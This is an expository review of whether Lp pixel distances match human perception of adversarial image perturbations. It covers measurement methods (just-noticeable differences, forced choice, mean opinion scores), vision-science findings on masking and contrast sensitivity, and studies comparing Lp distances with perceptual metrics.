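# How well Lp distance tracks human visual perception

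## Pixel distances and how human perception of images is measured

An adversarial example is an image altered so that an image classifier, a program that labels pictures, gets the label wrong, while a person sees no change, or at least no change in what the picture shows. Researchers usually measure the alteration with an Lp distance, which is computed from pixel differences alone, and assume that people cannot see the change if the distance is small. A modest number of experiments have tested this assumption on human observers.

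The usual definition shows why the distance matters so much. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, write it as three conditions. Take a classifier F and an image x of class c. An altered image x̂ is an adversarial example if

F(x) = c, and F(x̂) ≠ c, and D(x, x̂) ≤ ε.

An altered image is adversarial if the classifier labels the original correctly, it gives the altered image a different label, and the distance D between the two images is at most a budget ε. Without the limit on distance, a correctly labeled photograph of a dog would count as an adversarial version of a photograph of a cat. Only D and ε connect the definition to what people see. Most researchers compute D from pixel values. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*,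 surveyed 32 recent papers and found that 27 used an Lp distance.

### Computing an Lp distance

A computer stores a greyscale image as one brightness number per pixel and a colour image as three, for red, green and blue. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels is therefore a list of 268,203 numbers. Subtract the list for the reference image (the unchanged original) from the list for the changed image, and what remains is the perturbation, v. The Lp distance condenses v into a single number:

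‖v‖p = (|v₁|^p + |v₂|^p + … + |vₙ|^p)^(1/p)

The choice of p determines how much one large change counts relative to many small ones. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, list the three widely used versions. L2 is the ordinary Euclidean length of v. L-infinity is the limit of the formula as p grows, and it equals the largest single change. L0 is the number of values that changed, which is a convention because the formula breaks down at p = 0. Some researchers, including Carlini and Wagner, count pixels instead of colour values, and count a pixel once if any of its three colours differs, so two papers can report L0 figures that differ by up to a factor of three for the same image.

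A tiny example gives all three. Take four grey pixels with the values 50, 120, 120 and 200, and change the middle two to 123 and 116. The perturbation is (0, 3, −4, 0). Then:

- L0 = 2, because two values changed.
- L2 = √(3² + 4²) = 5.
- L-infinity = 4, the larger of the two changes.

These values are on the scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white) that image files commonly use. Many papers divide everything by 255, so that pixels run from 0 to 1. The same perturbation then has an L-infinity distance of 4/255, or about 0.016, and an L2 distance of 5/255, or about 0.020, while L0 is still 2. A budget of "8/255" is an L-infinity budget on the 0-to-1 scale. It allows each value to change by at most 8 of the 255 steps, roughly 3 per cent of the full range, and all 268,203 values may change at once. A pixel at 120, for example, may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Sen and colleagues describe this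 budget as common in the field. An L-infinity budget of 0.1 allows 25.5 steps, about three times as much.

Interpreting an L2 distance requires knowing the size of the image. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32 colour images, has 3,072 values per image, so the largest possible L2 distance between two of them is √3,072, or about 55.4. An L2 distance of 1 can come from changing one value across its whole range, which produces a single coloured dot, or from shifting all 3,072 values by about 4.6 steps each, which produces faint noise across the whole image.

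Calculating an Lp distance doesn't involve a human observer. Carlini and Wagner cite earlier work for the view that Lp distances approximate human perception reasonably well, but they concede that "no distance metric is a perfect measure of human perceptual similarity" and leave the search for a better one to others.

### Two claims inside one assumption

A researcher who treats "within the budget" as "looks the same" makes two claims at once, and Sharif and colleagues pull them apart:

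- Sufficiency: if D(x, x̂) ≤ ε, then x̂ looks the same as x.
- Necessity: if x̂ looks the same as x, then D(x, x̂) ≤ ε.

A single visible change within the budget refutes the claim that a small Lp distance is sufficient for two images to look the same, and a single change outside the budget that people overlook refutes the claim that it is necessary. The two claims are independent, so evidence against one does not refute the other.

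Sufficiency must also hold for every image within the budget, including images that no published attack would produce. Sharif and colleagues note that a visible change within the budget proves that the budget alone does not guarantee that a change will be invisible, but not that existing adversarial examples are visible, since an attack algorithm may produce faint changes for reasons unrelated to its budget.

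A larger ε makes necessity easier to satisfy and sufficiency harder. At ε = 0, sufficiency is trivially true because only the original image is within the budget, but necessity fails for any change that people overlook. At a very large ε, necessity holds but sufficiency fails, because visibly different images also fall within the budget. An experimenter therefore has to fix ε in advance or ask whether any value could satisfy both claims. Sen and colleagues picture two outlines around the reference image, one enclosing everything within the budget and the other enclosing everything that looks like the original to an average person. The assumption holds only if the outlines coincide. Type I errors are images that look like the original but lie beyond the budget, and type II errors are images within the budget that people can tell from the original.

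### Five ways to ask people

"Looks the same" is a loose phrase. Sharif and colleagues point out that two images may count as similar because both contain the colour blue, or because nobody can tell them apart. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) sort the possible demands on an attacker, several of which depend on what people perceive. A perturbation may have to be indistinguishable from the starting image, or it may only have to preserve the content. In other settings there is no starting image to compare with, and the picture only has to look real. Their example of preserved content is a pirated stream of a boxing match. The pirate wants to evade an automatic copyright filter, and viewers will tolerate cropping and other obvious changes as long as they can enjoy the fight.

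Experimenters have five main ways of putting such questions to people.

In the adjustment method used by Sen and colleagues, each participant started from an original photograph and pressed an arrow key to add one unit of a fixed perturbation at a time, for example to a block of pixels in the centre. Participants submitted the image when it first looked different from the original, and they could return to the original at any time. The stopping point is the just-noticeable difference, or JND, for that photograph and that direction of change. For a population, *Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression* (Mohammadi, Jenadeleh and colleagues, 2025) defines the threshold as the smallest distortion that a random observer detects with a probability of 50 per cent.

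The just noticeable difference (JND) has no universally accepted full definition, because the threshold depends on the size of the display, the viewing distance, the light in the room and how the experimenter presents the images. In a standard flicker test, one picture alternates between the original and the changed version, often eight times a second, while a second picture shows the original throughout, and the observer has to say which one is steady. In JPEG AIC-3, a newer protocol for testing image compression, experimenters make the images flicker, enlarge them twofold and double the pixel differences. People may miss a change when they step through images with an arrow key but see it plainly under flicker, so a reported JND means little without its viewing conditions.

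The method of adjustment relies on each person's own standard for saying "I see it", and a cautious person will stop later than a bold one. A two-alternative forced choice (2AFC) avoids this by making the observer pick one of two images, for instance the one with the distortion. Someone who sees no difference will still be right half the time by guessing. At the JND, the observer sees the difference in half the trials and guesses in the rest, so the expected share of correct answers is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Mohammadi and colleagues therefore equate 75 per cent correct answers with 50 per cent detection.

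Computer-vision researchers more often use forced choice with three images. The observer sees a reference and two distorted versions and picks the one that looks closer to the reference. *Evaluating Perceptual Distance Models by Fitting Binomial Distributions to Two-Alternative Forced Choice* (Hepburn, Santos-Rodriguez and Portilla, 2024) describes the largest collection of this type, BAPPS, which covers roughly 187,700 small image patches and 425 distortions. Experimenters can then check how often the version with the smaller distance to the reference is the one people chose. If four of five observers choose one version, a distance measure scores 0.8 on that triplet for ranking that version closer and 0.2 for ranking the other closer. Even a perfect measure therefore scores below 1 on triplets where observers disagree. The choices show which version looks more similar to the reference, but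 not whether the differences are visible. Both versions may look obviously different from the reference, or neither may look different, in which case observers are guessing.

In a **rating** experiment, the observer sees the changed image beside the original and grades the damage on a fixed scale. A common five-point scale runs from 5 for imperceptible through 4 for perceptible but not annoying, 3 for slightly annoying and 2 for annoying to 1 for very annoying. The average grade over observers is the mean opinion score (MOS). Experimenters can also show images one at a time and have observers grade them from excellent to bad. *Perceptual Visual Quality Assessment* (Zhou, Amirpour and colleagues, 2025) also describes the difference mean opinion score (DMOS), which is the average difference between observers' grades for the original and for the changed image.

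A mean opinion score (MOS) combines how many people notice a change with how much it bothers them. The average is 4.5 if half the observers see no change and half see one that doesn't annoy them, but also if three quarters see no change and one quarter find it slightly annoying. In its standard for picture-quality tests, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU, 2023) takes 4.5 as the threshold of visibility and warns that observers tend to avoid the ends of the scale, especially for high-quality pictures.

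Zhu, Amirpour and colleagues (2026), in *Is there a relationship between Mean Opinion Score (MOS) and Just Noticeable Difference (JND)?*, tested the link between ratings and thresholds on video compressed to the point where 75 per cent of viewers notice no difference from the original. If those viewers grade a clip 5 and the rest grade it 4, the MOS should be 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 4 = 4.75. Their 20 participants gave an average of 4.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.64 to 4.93. However, a clip's threshold can't be reliably inferred from its rating. Clips one noticeable step worse averaged 4.51, with an interval from 4.31 to 4.72, so a clip that scores 4.7 could belong to either group. Ratings of the original and the clip at the first threshold differed significantly for only about 11 per cent of the source videos, even though, by construction, a quarter of viewers could see a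 difference, so a small rating study that finds no significant difference is weak evidence that a change is invisible.

Experimenters can avoid the word "similar" by asking people what an image shows. Sharif and colleagues gave originals and altered versions to separate groups and compared the labels they chose. Images certainly look different if the groups disagree, but agreement only makes similarity likely, because people recognise a cat through a good deal of visible noise. Sen and colleagues object that, in an image of normal size, people may notice a small change well before they would call the object something else. Naming is therefore a lenient test for an attacker to pass, so failing it despite a small Lp distance is strong evidence that a small Lp distance is not enough to make images look similar.

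**Judging a single image.** In the last method, observers see an image without the original and judge whether it has been altered. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to test unrestricted attacks, which change colour, texture or content without any Lp budget. Each of the 346 participants rated 50 untouched photographs and 50 altered images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The untouched photographs averaged between 0.59 and 1.03, depending on the experiment. Because people looking for alterations report them even in untouched photographs, the score for altered images is meaningful only when compared with the score for real ones. *SCOOTER* accepts an attack as imperceptible if a statistical test shows that the two averages are within 0.2 points of each other. It does not treat a test's failure to find a difference as evidence that the images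 are equivalent.

The same image can pass one of these tests and fail another. If someone recolours a parked car in a street photograph from blue to green, everyone sees the change when the original is beside it. Everyone still names the object as a car, and a viewer who never saw the original has no reason to suspect an edit. Heavy grain over the whole photograph would also leave the car recognisable, but a viewer might well call the image altered even without seeing the original. A clean photograph of a dog, substituted for one of a cat, would look real but fail the naming test.

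Measured results show a similar gap between whether people can recognise what an image shows and whether they think it is real. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports tests of both on adversarial images made with an image generator. Three workers labelled each of 4,800 images, and their majority vote matched the intended content for 99.2 per cent. When asked whether the images were real or generated, workers called 74.3 per cent of one type real and 70.8 per cent of the other. Most of that shortfall comes from the generator, since workers called only 74.7 per cent of its unperturbed images real. Either result alone would give a misleading impression of how good the adversarial images were.

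### Scoring a distance against human ratings

A full-reference metric is any formula or network that scores a changed image against its original. The Lp distances are full-reference metrics, as are SSIM, which compares local brightness, contrast and pattern, and LPIPS, which compares the internal activations of a neural network. Researchers test how well such a metric predicts people's judgments of a set of images. For three-image forced choices, they count how often the metric's choice matches the human one. For ratings, they normally report a correlation, and there are two common types.

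Linear (Pearson) correlation measures how closely a plot of the metric against the ratings follows a straight line. It equals the covariance of the two divided by the product of their standard deviations. Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, compares only the order in which the metric and the ratings put the images. Both correlations range from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship of that type. A distance should rise as the MOS falls, so a good distance has a correlation near −1 with MOS, though many papers drop the minus sign.

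Five altered versions of one photograph, with invented scores, show how the two can part ways:

| Image | MOS | Metric P | Metric Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 21 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 20 |
| D | 2 | 4 | 40 |
| E | 1 | 10 | 50 |
| Linear correlation with MOS | | −0.89 | −0.96 |
| Rank correlation with MOS | | −1.00 | −0.90 |

Metric P puts all five images in the same order as people do, so its rank correlation is perfect. Its linear correlation is weaker because the distance increases from 4 to 10 between D and E while the rating drops by only one point. Metric Q is closer to linear but swaps B and C. Its rank differences are 0, 1, 1, 0 and 0, and their squares sum to 2, so its rank correlation has a magnitude of 1 − 6 × 2 / (5 × (5² − 1)) = 0.90. The sign is negative because distance rises as ratings fall. Q's larger units don't affect either correlation.

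Which metric is better depends on whether the leap or the swap matters more. Human quality ratings rarely have a linear relationship with a metric, so Mohammadi and colleagues first fit an S-shaped curve that converts metric values into predicted ratings, then compare the sizes of the predicted and actual ratings. This curve can correct much of the leap in P but not the swap in Q, because a curve that only rises or only falls never changes the order of the images.

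A high correlation of either type doesn't determine what the budget should be. A metric might rank the altered versions of every photograph perfectly but place the just-noticeable change at a distance of 3 in one photograph and 9 in another. A budget of 3 would exclude changes to the second photograph that nobody notices, while a budget of 9 would allow changes to the first that people can see.

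## The case that pixel distance is the wrong kind of measure

Engineers who compress and transmit images argued about pixel distance long before anyone studied adversarial examples. Their standard measure was mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared pixel differences. For an image with N values, MSE = L2²/N, so it ranks altered versions of an image in the same order as L2. In the subtitle of *Psychovisual Aspects Of Image Processing*, Girod (1991) asked what was wrong with MSE. In *Perceptual Image Distortion*, Teo and Heeger (1994) wrote that researchers had long accepted that MSE fails to predict visible distortion.

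Wang and Bovik (2009) argue in *Mean Squared Error* that MSE and every other Lp distance rest on four assumptions about vision, none of which holds even roughly. If they are right, no budget, large or small, can work for images in general, because an Lp distance leaves out most of the information that determines whether people see a change.

### What an Lp distance leaves out

The Lp formula is a sum over the perturbation v, and a sum doesn't depend on order, so moving the changes to other pixels doesn't affect the distance. The formula uses the absolute value of each change, so turning a brightening into an equal darkening doesn't affect the distance either. The original image doesn't appear in the formula. The perturbation (0, 3, −4, 0) from the earlier example therefore has the same distances as (4, 0, 0, 3), whichever four pixels they are applied to. These properties hold for every p.

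Wang and Bovik demonstrated that how bad an error looks depends on the arrangement of the pixels, the signs of the changes and the underlying image. They added random noise to a photograph, then sorted the pixels of the clean version by brightness and rearranged the noisy version in the same way. The pixel differences stayed the same, but the noise looked far worse in the sorted pair. Next, they changed every pixel of a photograph by 20 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. The picture simply looked brighter when all the changes were positive, but it was covered in grain when the signs were random. Finally, they constructed an error that followed the pattern of one photograph and added it to that photograph and to a second one, which looked much more damaged.

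Their fourth assumption is that all pixels matter equally. When they spread noise evenly over a portrait, it looked severe on the smooth skin of the face and was almost invisible in the textured areas.

Wang and Bovik altered a portrait of Einstein in six ways (more contrast, more brightness, two kinds of noise, JPEG compression and blur), each with an MSE between 306 and 313. The six pictures differ obviously in quality. They also used a computer to search for examples instead of choosing them by hand, with the same result. Images at the same L2 distance from the original form a sphere around it, and the search moved along that sphere towards the best and the worst image according to SSIM. The two resulting images look very different. Teo and Heeger had done something similar fifteen years earlier with a model of human vision, producing two Einsteins with nearly equal MSE, one far more visibly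 distorted than the other.

These are printed pictures for readers to judge, not experiments with recruited observers. Wang and Bovik also helped to develop SSIM, one of the alternatives they recommend. Still, the differences are large enough that few readers would dispute them. The size of the changes is a more serious limit. An MSE of 309 means a root-mean-square change of √309, or about 17.6 steps, so at least one pixel must change by at least that much, and none of the six Einsteins would fit within the common budget of 8/255. The demonstrations show that images at equal distances can look very different, but not that they do at the budgets attackers use.

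*Experimental Evaluation of Psychophysical Distortion Metrics for JPEG-Encoded Images* (Fuhrmann, Baro and Cox, 1993) compared distortion measures with the judgments of human observers, who found the point at which JPEG compression became just noticeable and ranked image blocks by how distorted they looked. MSE predicted neither result well, but some other simple point-by-point measures agreed well with the observers. That counts against the strongest version of the view that pixel distance is the wrong kind of measure, at least for a single type of distortion. The study could not show whether those measures would also work across different types, such as compression and blur.

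Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, makes the same complaint within adversarial machine learning. Rotating a picture slightly can produce a large Lp distance even though people hardly notice the change, while deleting a few important edges produces a small distance but greatly changes what people see. Borji concludes that no single Lp distance explains human judgments of similarity. He illustrates the point with a handwritten digit but reports no new measurements of people.

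### A patch and a set of stripes

Take a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with values from 0 to 1. Changing all 10,000 pixels by 0.02 gives

L2 = √(10,000 × 0.02²) = √4 = 2.

Changing only a 10-by-10 patch, by 0.2, gives

L2 = √(100 × 0.2²) = √4 = 2.

The first change shifts the whole image by about 5 steps out of 255, and the second makes a square differ from its surroundings by 51 steps. Most people would probably miss the first and see the second. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, an earlier report of their arrow-key experiment, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) give a median threshold of 9.5 steps for a change to every value of a panda photograph and 35 steps for an 8-by-12 block in a cat photograph.

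Replacing L2 with another Lp distance can separate the two changes, but no Lp distance accounts for where the changed pixels are. L-infinity separates the changes, at 0.02 and 0.2, and L0 separates them in the opposite direction, at 10,000 and 100. If the patch's 100 pixel changes were scattered at random across the image, however, the square would become isolated specks and every Lp distance would stay the same.

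The second example produces the largest possible distance. Let the columns of the image alternate between black (0) and white (1), each one pixel wide, and shift the whole pattern sideways by one pixel, with a new column continuing the pattern at the edge. Every black pixel becomes white and every white pixel becomes black, so

L2 = √(10,000 × 1²) = 100.

In a 10,000-pixel greyscale image of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, moving the stripes by one pixel changes every value from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The L2 distance from the original is then 100, the largest possible for an image of this size. Yet a viewer who saw the two versions one after the other, with a pause between them, could not tell which was which. Moving the stripes by one more pixel brings the distance back to 0. A grey image with every value at 0.5 has an L2 distance of √(10,000 × 0.5²) = 50 from the original,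 so by L2 an image with no stripes is half as far from the original as the same stripes moved by one pixel.

Stripes are an extreme case. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so a small shift produces a much smaller distance. Wang and Bovik's sideways shifts of the Einstein portrait gave an MSE of about 870, out of a maximum of 65,025 (255²). That was still nearly three times the MSE of the blurred and noisy versions, even though the shifts caused a negligible loss of quality. Whether people notice a shift also depends on how they are tested, and an observer might well see the stripes jump in a flicker test.

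### How visibility depends on the pattern, the picture and the viewer

Vision scientists had measured most of the relevant effects before adversarial examples existed. They mainly used gratings, which are patterns of light and dark bars, and tested how much contrast a person needs to see the bars. Contrast here means the difference in brightness between the brightest and darkest points, divided by twice the average brightness.

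The visibility of a grating depends heavily on the width of its bars. Campbell and Robson (1968), in *Application of Fourier Analysis to the Visibility of Gratings*, adjusted the contrast of gratings on a screen until they could barely detect them. They measured fineness as spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles in one degree of the visual field, which is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length. Sensitivity, defined as 1 divided by the threshold contrast, was highest at around 3 to 4 cycles per degree. It fell rapidly for finer bars and less steeply for very broad ones. Campbell and Robson were the only subjects, but later work supports the curve. *Beauty and the beholder* puts the average peak near 4 cycles per degree and individual peaks between 2 and 6.

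An Lp distance can't reflect this curve. A sine-wave grating of amplitude A spread over N pixels has an L2 length of about A√(N/2), whether its bars are broad or fine. The Lp distance also stays the same when the viewer steps back, although doubling the viewing distance doubles the cycles per degree and can make a visible pattern disappear.

Campbell and Robson also compared sharp-edged stripes with smooth ones. They matched the contrasts so that the smooth stripes equalled the main sine-wave component of the sharp ones, which carries 8/π², or about 81 per cent, of their energy. The L2 distance between the two patterns is therefore √(1 − 8/π²), or about 44 per cent, of the distance between the sharp-edged stripes and plain grey. At 8 cycles per degree, a subject could not tell the two patterns apart until their contrast reached about 40 times the detection threshold. Below that level, the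 stripes could be plainly visible even though the subject could not distinguish two patterns this far apart in L2 distance.

Texture hides changes, an effect called masking. Legge and Foley measured it in *Contrast masking in human vision* (1980). Three observers saw two brief exposures of a grating, the masker, and had to say which exposure also contained a second, faint grating. Without a masker, they needed a contrast of about 0.3 per cent to detect a faint grating of 2 cycles per degree. With strong maskers, the threshold rose as the 0.62 power of the masker's contrast, so doubling the masker's contrast raised the threshold by about half. By their fitted formula, a masker of 51 per cent contrast with the same bar width raised the threshold about 17-fold. Maskers with bars twice as wide raised it about 6-fold, and those with bars half as wide about 9-fold. Very faint maskers had the opposite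 effect, and one of 0.4 per cent contrast made the other grating about two and a half times easier to detect.

Teo and Heeger explain masking with a model in which each visual sensor responds to one orientation and one size of detail. Its response is

R = k·A² / (ΣA² + σ²),

where A is the sensor's raw signal, the sum runs over sensors for all orientations at the same place, and k and σ are constants. Consider a single sensor with k = σ = 1. In a blank area, raising A from 0 to 1 lifts R from 0 to 0.5. In a busy area, raising A from 10 to 11 lifts R from 0.990 to only 0.992. The raw change is the same size, but the response barely moves. Their full model needed four sets of constants to fit measured thresholds across the whole range of contrasts.

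The eye also adapts to the prevailing brightness. When Campbell and Robson dimmed the screen from 500 to 0.05 candelas per square metre, sensitivity fell and the curve shifted towards broader bars. The same change to an image can therefore be invisible on a dim display and visible on a bright one. But this may matter less on ordinary screens. Gottesman, Rubin and Legge (1981), in *A Power Law for Perceived Contrast in Human Vision*, found that perceived contrast grew as roughly the 0.7 power of physical contrast, with an exponent that hardly changed between 10 and 340 candelas per square metre.

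People see less fine detail in colour than in brightness. In measurements from 1985 that Wuerger (2020) counts among the most extensive of their kind, Mullen found that people stop seeing red-green and blue-yellow gratings at about 11 or 12 cycles per degree. Campbell and Robson could still detect light-dark gratings at 35. Mullen's subjects were more sensitive to brightness differences than to colour differences above 0.5 cycles per degree, and less sensitive to them below it. On a screwhere 40 pixels span one degree, one-pixel stripes have 20 cycles per degree. Black and white stripes of that width can be visible, while red and green ones of equal brightness blend into a single colour. An Lp distance gives the red, green and blue differences equal weight.

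Finally, people don't inspect every part of a picture equally. In the model that Legge and Foley fitted to their data, sensitivity to a grating of 2 cycles per degree halves roughly every six degrees away from the point of gaze. Mullen and Kingdom (2002) report that sensitivity declines much more steeply for red-green differences than for brightness. Attention may add to this effect. Sen and colleagues found that people noticed changes to 288 red values around a cat's eyes at a median of 37 steps, compared with 62 when the same number of changes were scattered over the picture. That comparison doesn't isolate attention, because the changes around the eyes were also closer together.

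Most of these measurements come from a few observers looking at simple patterns, so the exact ratios may not carry over to photographs, but they show why a single budget is hard to set. The budget that keeps a grating invisible on a blank background is about 17 times smaller than the one needed to include every invisible version of that grating on a strong matching texture. The smaller budget satisfies sufficiency but fails necessity because it excludes some changes people can't see, while the larger one satisfies necessity but fails sufficiency because it allows some they can.

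### What the view predicts

If pixel distance is the wrong kind of measure, experiments with people should show the following:

- At the same Lp distance, people notice compact or broad patterns sooner than scattered or very fine ones.
- People notice the same perturbation at a smaller distance on smooth pictures than on textured ones.
- Small shifts and rotations, and even changes of lighting, can go unnoticed at distances far beyond the usual budgets.
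- No choice of p brings the distances of just-noticeable changes close to a single value, even for one photograph.
- Metrics that take account of structure and masking predict people better than Lp distances do, above all when a test mixes several types of distortion.

The argument against pixel distance would be seriously weakened if very different kinds of change became noticeable at nearly the same distance. It could also be true in general but matter little in practice, if attacks produce only a narrow range of perturbations. Wang and Bovik ask engineers to choose a measure that suits the application, not to abandon MSE.

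## The case that pixel distance is good enough for small, noise-like changes

The stripes, shifts and textures in the last section show that one Lp distance can't work for every kind of change, but pixel distance could still be good enough for most attacks on classifiers, which add faint noise. For such noise, there is a mathematical argument that a small enough L2 budget excludes every visible change to a given image. There is also experimental evidence. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues, 2019), ranking adversarial images by L2 distance gave almost the same order as human judgments.

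### Why a small enough budget works

Let d be the difference a person perceives between an image x and a changed version x + v, on a scale where 1 is the just-noticeable difference. Suppose that d² varies smoothly with v, without jumps. It equals zero when v is zero and is never negative, so v = 0 is the bottom of a valley, and near the bottom of a valley a smooth function is approximately quadratic:

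d² ≈ vᵀGv

The perturbation v is a column of N changes to pixel values, and vᵀ is the same list as a row. G is an N by N table of numbers that depends on the image x, and vᵀGv is the sum of Gᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ over all i and j. Each diagonal entry of G measures how visible a change to one value is on its own, and each other entry measures how much changes to two values reinforce or cancel each other. If G has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, vᵀGv is the sum of the squared changes, and d is the L2 distance.

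G can be calculated from a model of vision that turns an image into a list of responses, where d is the L2 distance between two lists. If J is the table of rates at which each response changes with each pixel, a small v changes the responses by Jv. Then d² ≈ (Jv)ᵀ(Jv), so G = JᵀJ. *Derivatives and Inverse of Cascaded Linear+Nonlinear Neural Models* (2017) uses this method and finds that equally visible changes form an ellipsoid around the image, longer in some directions than in others.

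The axes of that ellipsoid are the eigenvectors of G, N perpendicular directions in which changes neither reinforce nor cancel one another. Each has an eigenvalue λ, the value of d² for a change of L2 length 1 in that direction. With λmin and λmax for the smallest and largest eigenvalues,

√λmin · ‖v‖₂ ≤ d ≤ √λmax · ‖v‖₂

The right-hand half of the inequality supports using pixel distance for small changes. If the L2 length of v is at most 1/√λmax, then d is at most 1, so the change stays at or below the just-noticeable difference whatever its pattern.

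Two neighbouring grey pixels are enough to show how this works. Measure their changes in steps out of 255, and suppose that

d² ≈ 0.13v₁² + 0.24v₁v₂ + 0.13v₂²

Brightening both pixels by 3 steps gives d² = 1.17 + 2.16 + 1.17 = 4.5, so d is about 2.1 and the change is visible. Brightening one by 3 and darkening the other by 3 gives d² = 1.17 − 2.16 + 1.17 = 0.18, so d is about 0.4 and nobody is likely to notice. Both changes have an L2 length of 4.24. The eigenvalues are 0.25 for changes in the same direction and 0.01 for opposite ones, so these changes reach the visibility threshold of d = 1 at L2 lengths of 1/√0.25 = 2 and 1/√0.01 = 10. An L2 budget of 2 therefore keeps any change to these two pixels from exceeding the threshold.

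This budget also excludes harmless changes. The unnoticeable changes fill an ellipse with half-axes of 2 and 10, and the safe circle of radius 2 covers a fifth of it. That share shrinks very fast as pixels are added. In a 100-pixel image where people overlook changes five times as long in half the directions as in the other half, the safe ball fills one part in 5⁵⁰, or roughly 10³⁵, of the region people would overlook. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) similarly argues that shrinking an Lp budget until it excludes changes that destroy an image's correct label also excludes changes that preserve it.

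The left-hand half of the inequality may be useless. Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026), in *JLD*, built a perceptual distance from a neural network and calculated its G for real photographs. At least 89 per cent of the pixel directions had an eigenvalue of zero. λmin is therefore 0 in their model, so no L2 length guarantees a visible change within the range where the quadratic approximation holds. This result comes from one model, and human vision may have fewer directions in which changes are invisible.

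A safe L2 length also implies a safe L-infinity budget. If each of an image's N values can change by up to ε, the L2 length of the change can reach √N times ε. For a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, √N is about 518, so by this argument the L-infinity budget must be about 518 times smaller than the safe L2 length to guarantee invisibility.

### Nobody knows the safe value

The argument proves that a safe budget exists for each image but doesn't give its size. Calculating it requires the largest eigenvalue of G for human observers. Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017) came closest to measuring this eigenvalue in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*. They calculated which directions each of several vision models predicted would be most and least noticeable in six photographs, then tested the predictions on people. An observer saw the original and the distorted photograph for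 one second each and picked the more distorted one, over 120 trials per distortion. The threshold was the amplitude at which the observer chose correctly 75 per cent of the time. If a model is right, thresholds should be proportional to 1/√λ.

Plain pixel error served as a baseline, since L2 treats every direction as equally visible. With 19 observers, each of the models fitted to human ratings beat the baseline on at least one of its two predictions. Three of the models had correlations between 0.82 and 0.86 with human ratings of images they had not been fitted to, yet a small model patterned on the early visual pathway predicted thresholds much better than the two neural networks. Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024) point out in *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* that models that fit the ratings equally well had quite different most and least noticeable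 directions. Doing well on ratings is therefore not enough to show that a model gives the right λmax.

It also varies from picture to picture. Saini and colleagues calculated that G was smaller in textured regions, which is consistent with the masking that vision scientists have measured. A single budget for all images would have to be small enough for the smoothest part of the picture where changes are easiest to see. Sen and colleagues also found that people's thresholds varied considerably, even under the best-fitting p they tried.

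The quadratic formula holds only near the reference image, and it must also hold as far out as the just-noticeable difference. *JLD* provides some evidence that it does. For one photograph, the contour of equal distance was predicted from G to extend 2.07 times as far towards colour changes as towards blur. The full metric gave 2.33, even though the distortions were sizeable.

### Why noise is the favourable case

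The safe ball guards against the worst pattern an image could receive. Random noise is not the worst pattern. Suppose the N pixel changes are independent and equally strong on average. The products vᵢvⱼ of different changes are then as often positive as negative and average out to zero, which leaves only the diagonal entries of G:

average d² = (‖v‖₂² / N) · (G₁₁ + G₂₂ + … + Gₙₙ)

The diagonal entries and the eigenvalues have the same sum, so the visibility of noise depends on the average eigenvalue rather than the largest.

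Individual samples of noise stay close to this average if many directions contribute. Suppose an image consists of 5,000 separate copies of the two-pixel image, and every pixel changes by 3 steps, up or down at random. Each pair contributes either 4.5 or 0.18 to d², with an average of 2.34. Over 5,000 pairs, the total typically differs from its average by only 1.3 per cent, and by the same percentage for weaker noise. Two such patterns of equal L2 length are therefore almost equally visible. L2 would then be an excellent measure of how visible random noise is on a given photograph, although the average eigenvalue still differs between photographs of, say, a clear sky and a gravel path.

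But adversarial noise, unlike random noise, is calculated from the classifier's gradients, which measure how each pixel affects the classifier's output. The resulting noise could change the image in ways to which people are sensitive, so testing whether L2 works for it requires experiments with human observers.

### How 18 people rated 360 adversarial images

Fezza and colleagues chose 12 photographs with a wide range of colours and textures from ImageNet, a standard collection for training classifiers. They cropped each to 299 by 299 pixels, the input size of the classifier Inception v3. Then they ran six attacks on every photograph at five strengths each, chosen to cover everything from imperceptible to severe damage. This produced 360 adversarial images. All six attacks, including the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and the method of Carlini and Wagner, use the classifier's gradients.

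Eighteen people aged 21 to 54 with no special training took part after passing tests of eyesight and colour vision. They sat in a laboratory with controlled lighting, about seven picture heights from the screen. They knew that the original was always on the left and the adversarial image on the right. They graded the damage on the five-point scale from imperceptible (5) to very annoying (1), in three sessions of at most 20 minutes. The average ratings covered the whole scale fairly evenly, except for an excess between 4.5 and 5 that came mainly from Deepfool, an attack whose changes are often undetectable.

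The researchers compared the ratings with the three usual Lp distances and 15 full-reference metrics. These are some of the results, without signs:

| Measure | Rank correlation | Linear correlation after curve fitting |
|---|---|---|
| MAD | 0.973 | 0.977 |
| L2 | 0.958 | 0.914 |
| PSNR | 0.958 | 0.962 |
| SSIM | 0.939 | 0.936 |
| L0 | 0.915 | 0.885 |
| L-infinity | 0.645 | 0.517 |

Fezza and colleagues conclude that Lp distances are unsuitable for measuring how visible adversarial perturbations are and that full-reference metrics are a solid replacement. Their results support that only for L-infinity and, more weakly, L0. L2 ordered the images more like people did than 13 of the 15 metrics, including SSIM. Only MAD (Most Apparent Distortion), a metric that models human vision, beat L2, and PSNR, a rescaled pixel error, tied with it. L2 looks weaker on linear correlation, but it still scored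 higher than seven of the 15 metrics.

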